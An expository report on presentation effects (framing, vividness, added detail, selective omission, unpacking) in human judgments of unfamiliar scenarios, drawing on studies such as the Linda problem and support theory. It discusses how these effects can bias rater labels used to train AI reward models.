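# How the presentation of a scenario changes human judgments of unfamiliar situations, and what follows when an AI writes the scenario

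## What is a person judging when the situation exists only as a description?

A presentation effect is a change in someone's judgment caused by how a writer describes a situation, when the situation itself stays the same. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, mostly with questions about gambles, medical treatments and public policy. The effects matter most when a person has only the description to go on. Many people are now in that position because AI developers ask them to judge descriptions of what an AI system did or might do, and then train systems on their answers. In this report, a *scenario* is a description of a real or hypothetical situation that a person has to judge. A *preference query* asks which of several scenarios or behaviours is better, or how good one of them is. The *rater* is the person who answers.

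Suppose a developer wants to know what an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) should do when it finds a stranger's unsecured records. Here are two ways to describe the case, both ending with the same question: should the agent delete the records, report them to the company that runs the server, or leave them alone?

> **Version A.** An AI agent is checking the links on a client's website. One leads to someone else's storage folder, which has no password. The folder holds a woman's chest scan, a doctor's letter with her diagnosis, and her home address. The client has not given the agent permission to work outside the client's site, and the agent cannot tell whether other copies of these records exist. Nine in ten folders like this never receive an outside visitor.

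> **Version B.** An AI agent is checking the links on a client's website. One link leads to a storage folder with no password. Anyone who clicks can look inside a woman's chest, read a doctor's letter naming her illness, and learn her street and house number. One in ten folders of this kind receives an outside visitor. Last week a data broker copied the folder next to it.

Both versions, including the figure, are invented, so any prediction of readers' answers is a guess. Still, Version A seems to favour reporting the records or leaving them alone, while Version B makes deletion look almost like a duty.

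### Four differences between the versions

Version B contains a claim that Version A lacks: the data broker. This is plain addition.

Version B is also more vivid. *Vividness* is the degree to which a description is concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging. Both versions mention the scan, the letter and the address, but only Version B leads the reader to picture them. Writers seldom make a description more vivid without also adding a claim or two. On a strict reading, for example, "anyone who clicks" asserts slightly more than "has no password".

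The visitor figure is an example of *framing*, which means describing the same facts in different words. Saying that nine in ten folders never receive a visitor gives the same information as saying that one in ten does.

Finally, Version B leaves out that the folder belongs to somebody else, that the agent has no permission to work there, and that other copies may not exist. This is *selective omission*, which can mislead readers even when every sentence in Version B is true.

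Vividness and framing, in their pure form, do not change the content of a scenario, but addition and omission do. So a rater who answers "report" to Version A and "delete" to Version B has not necessarily reasoned badly, because the two versions contain different evidence.

### Likelihood and desirability

The question about the records calls for two judgments. One is about *likelihood*, or how probable it is that an outsider will open the folder before its owner closes it. The other is about *desirability*, or how bad that would be compared with losing the records. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) describes how the two combine. Someone who acts without knowing the consequences in effect accepts a gamble, and on the standard account, the value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

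For the folder, let *p* be the probability that an outsider opens it and *H* the harm if that happens. Let *q* be the probability that the folder holds the only copy of the records, and *L* the harm to the woman if that copy is lost. Leaving the records alone has an expected harm of *pH*, and deleting them has an expected harm of *qL*, so deletion is better than inaction when *pH* is greater than *qL*. Reporting destroys nothing and leaves a smaller probability *p′* that someone gets in before the company acts, so its expected harm is *p′H*. This calculation ignores any wrong in acting without permission, which some raters will weigh heavily. The data broker in Version B raises *p*, the vivid wording may raise *H*, and the omission hides *q* from the reader. If a rater then answers "delete", nobody can tell from that answer which quantity changed.

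Kahneman and Tversky also suggest that people weight probabilities unevenly, so that a rise from 0% to 5% affects a choice more than a rise from 30% to 35%. If they are right, mentioning a possibility in a description can give it more weight than its probability warrants, and omitting it can keep people from considering it at all.

The calculation treats *p* and *H* as separate numbers, but people may not judge them separately. Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016), in *No Child Left Alone*, asked people how much danger a child faced while a parent was away. Within a given scenario, only the reason for the absence varied, as Stanford explains in *Home Alone*, a press notice about the study. In one condition a car had hit the mother; in others she had left on purpose. People judged the child to be in greater danger when the mother had chosen to leave, and the less acceptable her reason, the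 greater the danger they saw. This is hard to defend as an inference from the facts, because a mother hit by a car had, if anything, less chance to leave her child somewhere safe.

The researchers then asked some participants a separate question about whether the mother had done wrong. They expected that people who could voice their disapproval there would keep it out of their risk estimates. *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2016) reports that the estimates instead rose further. Asking for the two judgments separately does not seem to stop people from mixing them.

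But the leak is far from universal. Its best-known supposed form is wishful thinking, in which people overrate the chance of what they want. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked how likely they were to draw one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour meant a gain than when it meant a loss. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), reviewing the experiments, add that a correlation between what people want and what they expect cannot establish the bias. A football supporter may expect her team to win because she wants it to, or because she chose a team that usually wins. The case of the abandoned child differs from the jar in several ways. It involves moral disapproval and, more relevant to scenarios, people can look at the beads but have to construct the child's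 danger from a few sentences.

### Description invariance

Framing effects violate a rule that Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call *invariance*: different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. They count two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them that way. Their 1984 article turns this into something close to a test. If people recognise two versions as equivalent when they see them together, they should give the same answer when they see each alone.

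People often respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. One of Tversky and Kahneman's examples concerns two treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 patients live through surgery and the period just after it, and that all 100 live through radiation therapy. Others read that 10 of 100 die during surgery or just after it, and that none die during radiation. The one-year and five-year figures were also equivalent in the two versions. Of those who read about survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths.

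By the same rule, the probability of an event should not depend on how somebody describes it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, cite an experiment in which people rated "death from homicide" as less probable than "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory on such findings. Its starting premise is that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so different descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Hadjichristidis and colleagues dispute some of the theory's predictions but keep that premise.

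People don't automatically translate a description into a standard form before judging it, although they do something similar when they look at objects. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, a white circle seen at a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and circular, because vision corrects for the angle and the light. But a patient who reads how many people died doesn't convert the figures into numbers of survivors before deciding. A rater judging an unfamiliar case is even worse off, because she usually sees only one version and has no experience of the situation to check it against.

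Invariance lets us say which shifts in judgment are errors. If a rater's answer changes when "nine in ten never receive a visitor" is replaced with "one in ten receives a visitor", she has made a mistake by her own standards, since she would accept that the sentences are equivalent. But we can't tell from the change alone which answer is wrong. This matters for vividness, where the shift also violates invariance but can be defended on the grounds that she may have overlooked the harm in the dry list and taken it in only when she read the vivid version.

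If the query adds the data broker as a fact, a rater may properly think it more likely that someone will copy this folder too. But if the query asks how likely it is that an outsider will open the folder *and* sell the records, nobody should give that a higher probability than the outsider opening the folder, because every case of opening and selling is also a case of opening. People who do so commit the *conjunction fallacy*. With selective omission, the reader may make no error. She gives a sound answer about the case described, and the problem arises when somebody applies that answer to the real case.

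### From an answer to a reward model

In AI training the rater's answer goes on to do work that she never sees. The usual route has four steps:

1. A developer shows the rater a preference query.
2. The rater answers, and the developer stores the answer as a *label*.
3. The developer fits a neural network to a large number of labels until it predicts them well. This network, the *reward model*, can then score behaviour that no rater has judged.
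4. The developer trains the agent by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent comes to do more of whatever earns a high score.

The label for the folder might be just the word "delete". It doesn't record that the description lacked a sentence about permission, or how dangerous the rater thought the situation was. And if the wording biases most raters in the same direction, hiring more of them won't remove the bias.

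A rater's label may not record her own preference. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, compare raters to jurors, because a company can ask them to apply a rubric on its behalf, whatever they think of it. A rubric probably leaves less room for presentation effects where its rules are clear. But *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the written principles for AI behaviour often conflict or leave gaps, so the people who rank a model's outputs have to arbitrate between them. For example, a rubric that requires the agent both to protect personal data and to respect other people's property doesn't settle the case of the folder.

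Developers have a good reason to ask about unusual situations, even though asking only about ordinary ones would avoid much of this. People with different values can agree about ordinary cases. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway train so that it harms one person instead of several. Someone who counts only consequences and someone who refuses on principle to divert harm onto another person will agree whenever one of the tracks is empty, so no number of labels from such cases can show which value system a person holds. The two disagree only in the rare case where there are more people on the current track and somebody on the other. The folder case likewise separates "protect people's data" from "don't touch what isn't yours", two rules that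 call for the same action on most working days.

Their method, ReQueST, looks for such cases automatically. It first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment works, then uses this to invent *trajectories*, which here are sequences of states and actions. (For the AI agents of later sections, a trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and results.) A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several copies of the reward model train on the labels. ReQueST then chooses the queries whose answers should most improve the reward model, which is called *active query selection*. It looks for four kinds of behaviour: behaviour that the copies score differently, behaviour they score highly (in case the high score is a mistake), behaviour they score as dangerous, and behaviour unlike anything already labelled. Because the dangerous cases are hypothetical, a person can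 object to them without any agent having to cause the harm first.

In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The older methods that Reddy and colleagues compared it with recognised none, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. However, the "users" in these experiments were programs that already had the correct reward, so they could not misread a query. The results therefore support asking about hypothetical cases, but they do not show how well people would answer.

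Researchers have since produced many more hypothetical cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes how twelve leading language models responded to more than 300,000 generated scenarios that each force a choice between values. Violations of the developers' written specifications were 5 to 13 times as frequent where the models disagreed strongly. The respondents were models rather than people, but the purpose was similar to that of ReQueST, which was to find cases that existing guidance does not cover.

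Anyone who writes such queries has to decide, in some form, how realistic to make them, and Reddy and colleagues built this choice into their method. ReQueST picks the trajectory *τ* that maximises *J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*), where *J* measures how informative the query would be, *p* is the trajectory's probability under the learned model of the environment, and *λ* sets how much realism counts. If *λ* is zero, the method can produce queries that a user cannot understand, and if it is very high, the queries stay close to familiar behaviour and miss the interesting cases. The useful settings lie in between, where a rater can follow the cases but has probably never met them, so her judgment may well be less steady to begin with.

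## Why does added detail make a scenario seem more likely?

Readers often find a more detailed scenario more likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to be true and should make the scenario seem less likely. Neither statistical training nor a career in forecasting reliably prevents this error.

### The conjunction rule

The rule that such readers break is short. For any two events A and B,

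P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

P(A and B) can't exceed P(B) because B can happen either with A or without it. P(B) therefore equals P(A and B) plus P(B without A), and the last term can't be negative. Imagine 1,000 unsecured folders like the one with the chest scan, of which outsiders open 100 and sell the records from 30. Higher demand from buyers could raise the 30 to at most 100, because outsiders can only sell records from folders they have opened.

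The probability that two details are both true is P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), so each added detail multiplies the scenario's probability by a number no greater than 1. If a scenario contains five details, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario is about 33% likely.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used the conjunction rule to test intuition because a researcher can apply it without knowing the correct probabilities. Two sensible people may disagree about the chance of a war next year, but neither can consistently think that a war starting with a border incident is more likely than a war starting in any way at all.

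### A detail that fits and a detail that explains

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright single woman of 31. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Nothing in the description suggests that she works in a bank. They asked 142 students which statement was more probable, "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", and 85% chose the longer one.

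Tversky and Kahneman explain this by *representativeness*, judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. A feminist bank teller matches the sketch of Linda better than a bank teller does. When 88 other students ranked the statements by resemblance alone, 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and that above "bank teller". This is reasonable as a judgment of resemblance, but people gave almost the same ranking when asked about probability. When the researchers dropped the sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", nearly everyone judged "feminist bank teller" no more probable than "bank teller". Feminism had made the statement seem more probable because it fitted the sketch.

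People might have taken "bank teller", printed next to the longer statement, to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, so the researchers had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale. In that group, 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the researchers changed the shorter statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell, but only to 57%.

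Physicians made the same mistake about patients. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more probable than the untypical symptom alone. Sixty of the 62 physicians the researchers asked said they had taken each symptom to be one among several, so they had not read "paralysis" as "paralysis and nothing else".

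Statistical training helped only when it was easy to notice that the rule applied. When the two statements about Linda were part of a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, about the same share as among undergraduates. In the rating version, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses broke it.

A detail can also make a scenario seem more likely by supplying a cause, even if it fits nobody's character. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Most of them (58%) thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. In another version, the longer statement said that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and that an unrelated man, Mr. G., was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%. Each half of the statement was as probable as before, but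 age no longer explained the heart attack.

Adding a motive can also make an action seem more likely. Another problem described a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was again under investigation. One group of students ranked possible findings by likelihood, including that he had killed an employee. A second group read that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the finding that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted.

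### Forecasts with and without a story

People made the error in the Linda problem even though they could compare the two statements. Raters usually see only one version of a scenario, so experiments in which different people judged each version are more relevant to them.

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chance of several events in the following year, on a scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half of them read about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half read about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. The flood alone received 2.2% and the earthquake with the flood 3.1%. (These are geometric means, a kind of average that suits answers which differ by multiples.)

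That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%. The gap was smaller for a question about American oil consumption. Participants estimated the chance of a 30% drop at 0.22%, and the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller because anyone who thinks of a large drop in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

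Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The contradiction appears when someone combines the two groups' answers, as developers do when they fit a reward model to labels from many raters. Even a careful person would find it hard to prevent, because for every event she judged, she would have to look for a narrower version that might seem more probable to her. Few people have the time or a reason to do this.

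The published gaps understate the inconsistency. Suppose the forecasters believed that half of all possible breaks in relations would follow an invasion of Poland. Then a group that gave 0.14% for the break should have given 0.07% for both the invasion and the break. The 0.47% estimate for both is almost seven times that. Readers may also overrate a detailed scenario without rating it above the simpler one, by lowering their estimate too little for the added detail. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say the results do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary life. The evidence on the professionals also covers only two very improbable events.

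Tversky and Kahneman propose that a cause has this effect because people find it easier to judge how likely an invasion is to lead to a break than how likely the invasion and the break are together. In their account, the high answer to the easier question raises the answer to the harder one. They tested whether people substitute one question for the other, using a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages. Students who estimated what percentage of the men *over 55* had had a heart attack said 59% on average. Those who had broken the rule on the original question had said that 45% of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Substitution alone therefore doesn't explain the answers, but the easier question might still have influenced them.

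### Unpacking a general description

Adding the invasion of Poland narrows the event. Unpacking an event only names some of the cases it already includes, so it shouldn't change how likely people judge the event to be, but *Support Theory* predicts that it will.

In the theory, a description H has a certain amount of support, *s*(H), which reflects the evidence for it that a person can bring to mind. The judged probability of H rather than an alternative A is

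*s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A)).

Naming particular cases of a hypothesis can increase the support people see for it, either because it reminds them of cases they had forgotten or because it makes familiar cases more prominent. Naming cases of the alternative increases the support people see for the alternative, so they judge the original hypothesis less likely.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who all read the same description of a young actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others divided it between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy, appendicitis, a kidney infection, pelvic inflammatory disease and "none of the above". The last four options on the long list cover the same possibilities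 as "none of the above" on the short one, so they should have received the same total. Instead, the average was 50% for the short list and 69% for the long one. Gastroenteritis averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

We can use the formula to estimate how much support the extra names added, if we treat the averages as one doctor's judgments and set the combined support for gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy at 1. On the short list, everything else received 50%, so its support was also 1. On the longer list, it received 69%, which requires a support of 0.69/0.31, or about 2.2, so naming three diseases more than doubled its support.

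Here the longer list may have jogged the doctors' memories, but unpacking must also work in some other way. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 physicians about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome: that he would die in hospital, that he would leave but die within a year, that he would live between one and ten years, or that he would live longer. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. No physician forgets that a patient may live for five years, so the outcome each question spelled out seems to have got more attention than the outcomes it left unmentioned.

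Added detail does not seem to make a scenario feel more likely simply because people overrate anything they are asked about. If that were the reason, estimates for two opposite outcomes would add up to well over 100%. But when medical students estimated either the man's chance of surviving his stay in hospital or his chance of dying there, the averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%.

The most telling result for preference queries comes from a study of decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, and asked whether they would order a scan of her head. Both versions of the description mentioned that many diagnoses were possible. 20% of students said they would order the scan when sinusitis was the only example named, compared with 32% when the description named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. The students who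 read the shorter version surely knew that headaches have other causes.

Unpacking a description can also make it seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues told 162 students about a cheerful eight-year-old girl who loves her stuffed animals. They asked some students how likely it was that she hated "some types of pets", others about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others about "horses or some other types of pets". All three phrases cover the same pets. Across seven similar items, students judged the general description 56.2% likely on average. Naming an example that fitted well, like tarantulas, barely changed this (57.3%), but naming one that fitted badly, like horses, lowered it to 44.6%.

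The untypical example affected estimates only when it was part of what people were judging. When students memorised a list of words that included "horses" and then answered the general question, their estimates hardly changed (55.0%). Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people ordinarily read a category as if it contained only its typical members, so naming an untypical one brings in a weak case. They also suggest that people may sum the support for each case when they think about frequencies, which a weak case would not lower, but average it when they judge by similarity, which a weak case would lower.

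Seven items are weak support for a general law, and the lack of a clear rise from well-fitting examples is somewhat at odds with the results with doctors. Still, the direction of the effect seems to depend on the examples. A writer who lists three far-fetched ways the folder could do harm might well make harm seem less likely than if she had listed none.

### Misreading, noise and effort

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, attribute the preference for the feminist bank teller to the ambiguity of the word "probable" rather than to bad reasoning. In everyday language, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "believable given the evidence". Listeners also normally assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, Linda's biography is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule gives the answer without it. So a cooperative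 listener chooses a meaning that makes the biography useful, and under that meaning the feminist bank teller is the more plausible character.

Eighteen students in Munich did the Linda problem and then explained "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. That fits the argument that people who break the rule are reading "probability" in a non-mathematical sense. But the study was tiny, and the students paraphrased the word after they had answered, so those who had judged by resemblance might have explained it to match.

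The word "probable" can't account for the whole effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to bet on one of two sequences appearing somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red-green-red-red-red, and the other was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. But it has more green, which makes it look more like the die, and 65% of those playing for real money chose it. The bet didn't use the word "probable", and the forecasters in Istanbul answered in percentages.

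If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, the rater isn't at fault, but her label is still wrong if she means "this is a convincing story" and the developer records "this is likely". In that case, a better-worded question might be enough to fix the problem.

Costello and Watts attribute the errors to random noise in reasoning that otherwise follows the rules of probability. If someone's estimates of B and of "A and B" both vary randomly, the estimate for "A and B" will sometimes be higher, especially when the true probabilities are close. They are close when A is almost certain given B, as when the added detail fits well. Noise can therefore explain why a linked detail produces more errors than an unlinked one.

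However, if the noise is the same for both estimates and as likely to raise them as to lower them, "A and B" should come out higher at most half the time, so noise of this kind cannot account for the 85%. But suppose a person estimates how common an event is by recalling cases, and miscounts each with probability *d*. A true proportion *p* then comes out on average as *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d*, which pushes small proportions upward. With *d* at 10%, a true 5% becomes 14%. If a conjunction is harder to count, so that *d* is 15%, a true 4% becomes about 18%, and the rarer event looks more common. These figures are invented, but they show that noise can reverse even a group average. It is less clear how noise in recall would explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They showed 58 students two arguments about Linda, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing than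 the one that stated the conjunction rule.

Another objection is that students in these experiments had no reason to try. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement version of the Linda problem to 361 students. Some worked alone, and others could talk in a group before each member answered. Some received $2 whatever they answered, and others received $4 if they answered correctly.

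| Share who broke the rule | Flat payment | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. Their baseline error rate of 58% is well below the original 85%, and the rate falls steeply across the table. Some of the effect of money may have come from a hint, since people offered the $4 were also told that there was a correct answer. Discussion helped less than it could have. If people saw the point independently, and anyone who saw it could always convince the others, a 58% error rate for individuals would imply about 34% for pairs and 20% for groups of three.

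More importantly for raters, these students saw both statements. Effort and discussion help people notice that one statement includes the other. In the die game, where few people noticed this, real money made little difference (65% chose the losing bet with it, 62% without). A rater who sees only the detailed scenario has no second statement to compare it with, so higher pay or a second opinion from someone who read the same text would probably do little for her.

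### Counting people instead of judging one

Small changes to the question can have large effects. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of the students gave the larger figure for the narrower group. When students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the share making this error fell to 31%. When they were instead told that the survey covered 100 men and asked how many belonged to each group, it fell to 25%. With both changes, it fell to 11%.

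Tversky and Kahneman think that counts lead people to picture a set of individuals, in which they can see one group inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that counts work because "how many" has only a mathematical meaning. These students answered both questions, but for labelling it matters whether counts still help someone who answers only one.

Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1996 that when the same people estimated how many women were "bank tellers" and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", they mostly obeyed the rule that a group can't be smaller than a part of it. But when different people estimated each number, the estimates were still higher for "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig replied that "and" can add groups together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In his experiment, students estimated that of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers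 and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". When he changed the second description to "bank tellers *who are* active in the feminist movement", the estimate for it fell to 125.

The opponents, Hertwig and Kahneman, then ran a test together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments in which each person estimated the size of only one of the groups being compared. The crucial wording was "bank tellers *and are* feminists", which is hard to read as adding two groups together. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. The experiments also differed in how many filler questions, such as ones about high-school teachers, accompanied the main one.

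Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 Americans recruited online, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They left out the fillers and registered their predictions in advance. The table gives the participants' average estimates, out of 100 people like Linda.

| | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
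| Mellers and colleagues, one filler | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no filler | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five fillers | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no filler | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In the joint test, the first experiment, with one filler, supported Kahneman. Each side then proposed another experiment and got the result it had predicted. The wording "and are" removed the effect in Hertwig's experiment, which had no fillers, but the effect returned in Kahneman's, which had five. Both later agreed that fillers encourage people to compare, which makes the effect more likely. Kahneman thought that people read a question's wording more carefully when it stands alone. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had mainly lowered the estimate for bank tellers, and he warned against trusting any comparison between separate groups. He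 cited a paper by Birnbaum on how to show, by that method, that 9 is greater than 221. The warning is partly justified, because people who see different questions may have different comparisons in mind. But it applies less to numbers out of 100 than to vague ratings, and labels from separate raters have the same weakness.

The replication contradicts Hertwig on the point he had been right about. Without fillers, "and are" raised the estimate as much as "and" did, to roughly double the figure for bank tellers. So counting does not remove the effect when each person sees only one version, and the ambiguity of "and" does not explain it.

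The same people also read about James, a talented and rebellious dropout from a bohemian family who went to Asia to learn crafts. But the added detail did not raise their estimates for him. They estimated that 18.4 in 100 people like him were Republicans, compared with 15.2 for "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 when the wording used "and are". The joint test had also given mixed results for James.

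Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch of James matched its added detail less well. Participants thought that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 in 100 people like James were artists. They were also less surprised by the idea of James being a Republican than by the idea of Linda working in a bank. Earlier research also found the effect more often when the basic event looks improbable and the added detail looks probable. If that is right, deliberately unusual scenarios are more prone to the effect than ordinary ones, because their writers start with a rare event and look for a detail that makes it believable.

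## Do vividness and imagining change judgment by themselves?

Describing the same facts more vividly changes people's judgments a little on average, and sometimes in the opposite direction from what the writer intended. Asking people to imagine an outcome can make them judge it more likely, but this seems to depend on how easily they can imagine it.

The earthquake in the flood problem and the feminism in the Linda problem were new claims, so those problems don't test vividness by itself. To do that, researchers need to give two groups the same content, written more vividly for one group.

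### Imagining an outcome

Earlier studies had found that a hypothetical event seems more likely to people after they explain how it could come about. Carroll (1978) proposed in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* that imagining the event might be enough. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his chances were better than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prize for successful teams. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome, but their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it.

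The football experiment gave a mixed result. Imagining a good season had no effect on predictions of the team's record, even though the record measures a good season more directly than an invitation does. Perhaps the students could picture an invitation but not a win-loss record. Another possible explanation for both experiments is that students took the request to imagine an outcome, such as a Carter victory, as a hint about what the researcher expected.

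Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that after people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, they believed more strongly that this could happen to them. The researchers also went door to door, telling some householders about the benefits of a cable television service and asking others to imagine enjoying those benefits. Imagining the service affected both what people said and whether they later signed up. But signing up is a choice, and imagining the service may have made it seem more attractive without changing any estimate of probability.

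Following an instruction to imagine something also takes more work than reading a vivid sentence. These experiments therefore apply most directly to queries that begin "Imagine that you are the woman whose scan is in the folder", and less directly to queries that only describe the scan vividly.

### Ease as a sign of probability

The usual explanation starts from the *availability heuristic*, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. People who use it judge how common or probable something is by how easily it comes to mind. They may estimate the local divorce rate by recalling divorces among people they know, or a politician's chance of defeat by thinking of ways he could lose support. This often works because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones.

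A rater who reads about an unfamiliar situation has no examples to recall, so she has to imagine the events. Kahneman and Tversky called judging by how easily one can do this the *simulation heuristic*. In their example, a traffic jam makes two men half an hour late for their flights. One misses his flight by half an hour, and the other misses his by only five minutes because it left late. Both had expected to miss their flights, but more people thought the second man would be more upset, because it is easier to imagine how he could have caught his plane.

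If ease is what matters, imagining an event should make it seem less likely when it is hard to imagine. Sherman and colleagues (1985) found this with a disease. Imagining the disease raised people's estimates of their chance of catching it when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as a headache, and lowered them when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. The result also counts against the idea that people only took the task as a hint to give higher estimates, since both groups had the same task and a hint should have raised both sets of estimates.

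Recalling examples can produce a similar reversal. Schwarz (2023) explains that people judge their risk to be lower after recalling many things they do that increase it than after recalling only a few. Recalling many is difficult, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there can't be many to recall. In another experiment, people rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve times they had been unassertive than after recalling twelve times they had been assertive.

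People seem to treat ease of recall as evidence, and they discount it when they can attribute it to something else. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment that gave 28 students a false explanation for how easy or hard it was to recall examples. Their frequency estimates were lowest when they believed something irrelevant in the setting had helped them recall, and highest when they believed it had hindered them. The sample is small, but the result fits the theory well, because an account based only on which examples people recall wouldn't predict it.

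A scenario can also be easy to process for reasons unrelated to the event. Schwarz notes that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when strong contrast between the print and the background makes it easy to read. A writer can therefore make a scenario easier to process, and perhaps more believable, without making it more vivid. But *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports that telling people more about an outcome's causes regularly makes it seem less likely.

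### Separating vividness from content

Experiments on vividness usually ask whether a message changes attitudes or intentions, and few keep the content strictly constant. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, counted twelve ways experimenters had made messages vivid. Some replaced abstract words with concrete ones, which keeps the content nearly constant. Others added photographs, or replaced statistics with one person's story, which contains facts that the statistics don't.

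Field studies have a similar problem. Gonzales, Aronson and Costanzo (1988), in *Using Social Cognition and Persuasion to Promote Energy Conservation*, trained nine home energy auditors to speak vividly, but also to personalise their advice, get a commitment from the householder and talk about losses instead of gains. The effect of vividness therefore can't be separated from the effects of the other techniques.

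Rewriting a message to be vivid can easily add a new claim, as the messages in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (Smith and Shaffer, 2000) show. The plain version says that alcohol slows a driver's reactions and makes an accident more likely. The vivid version warns of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", which adds a claim about how serious the accidents are.

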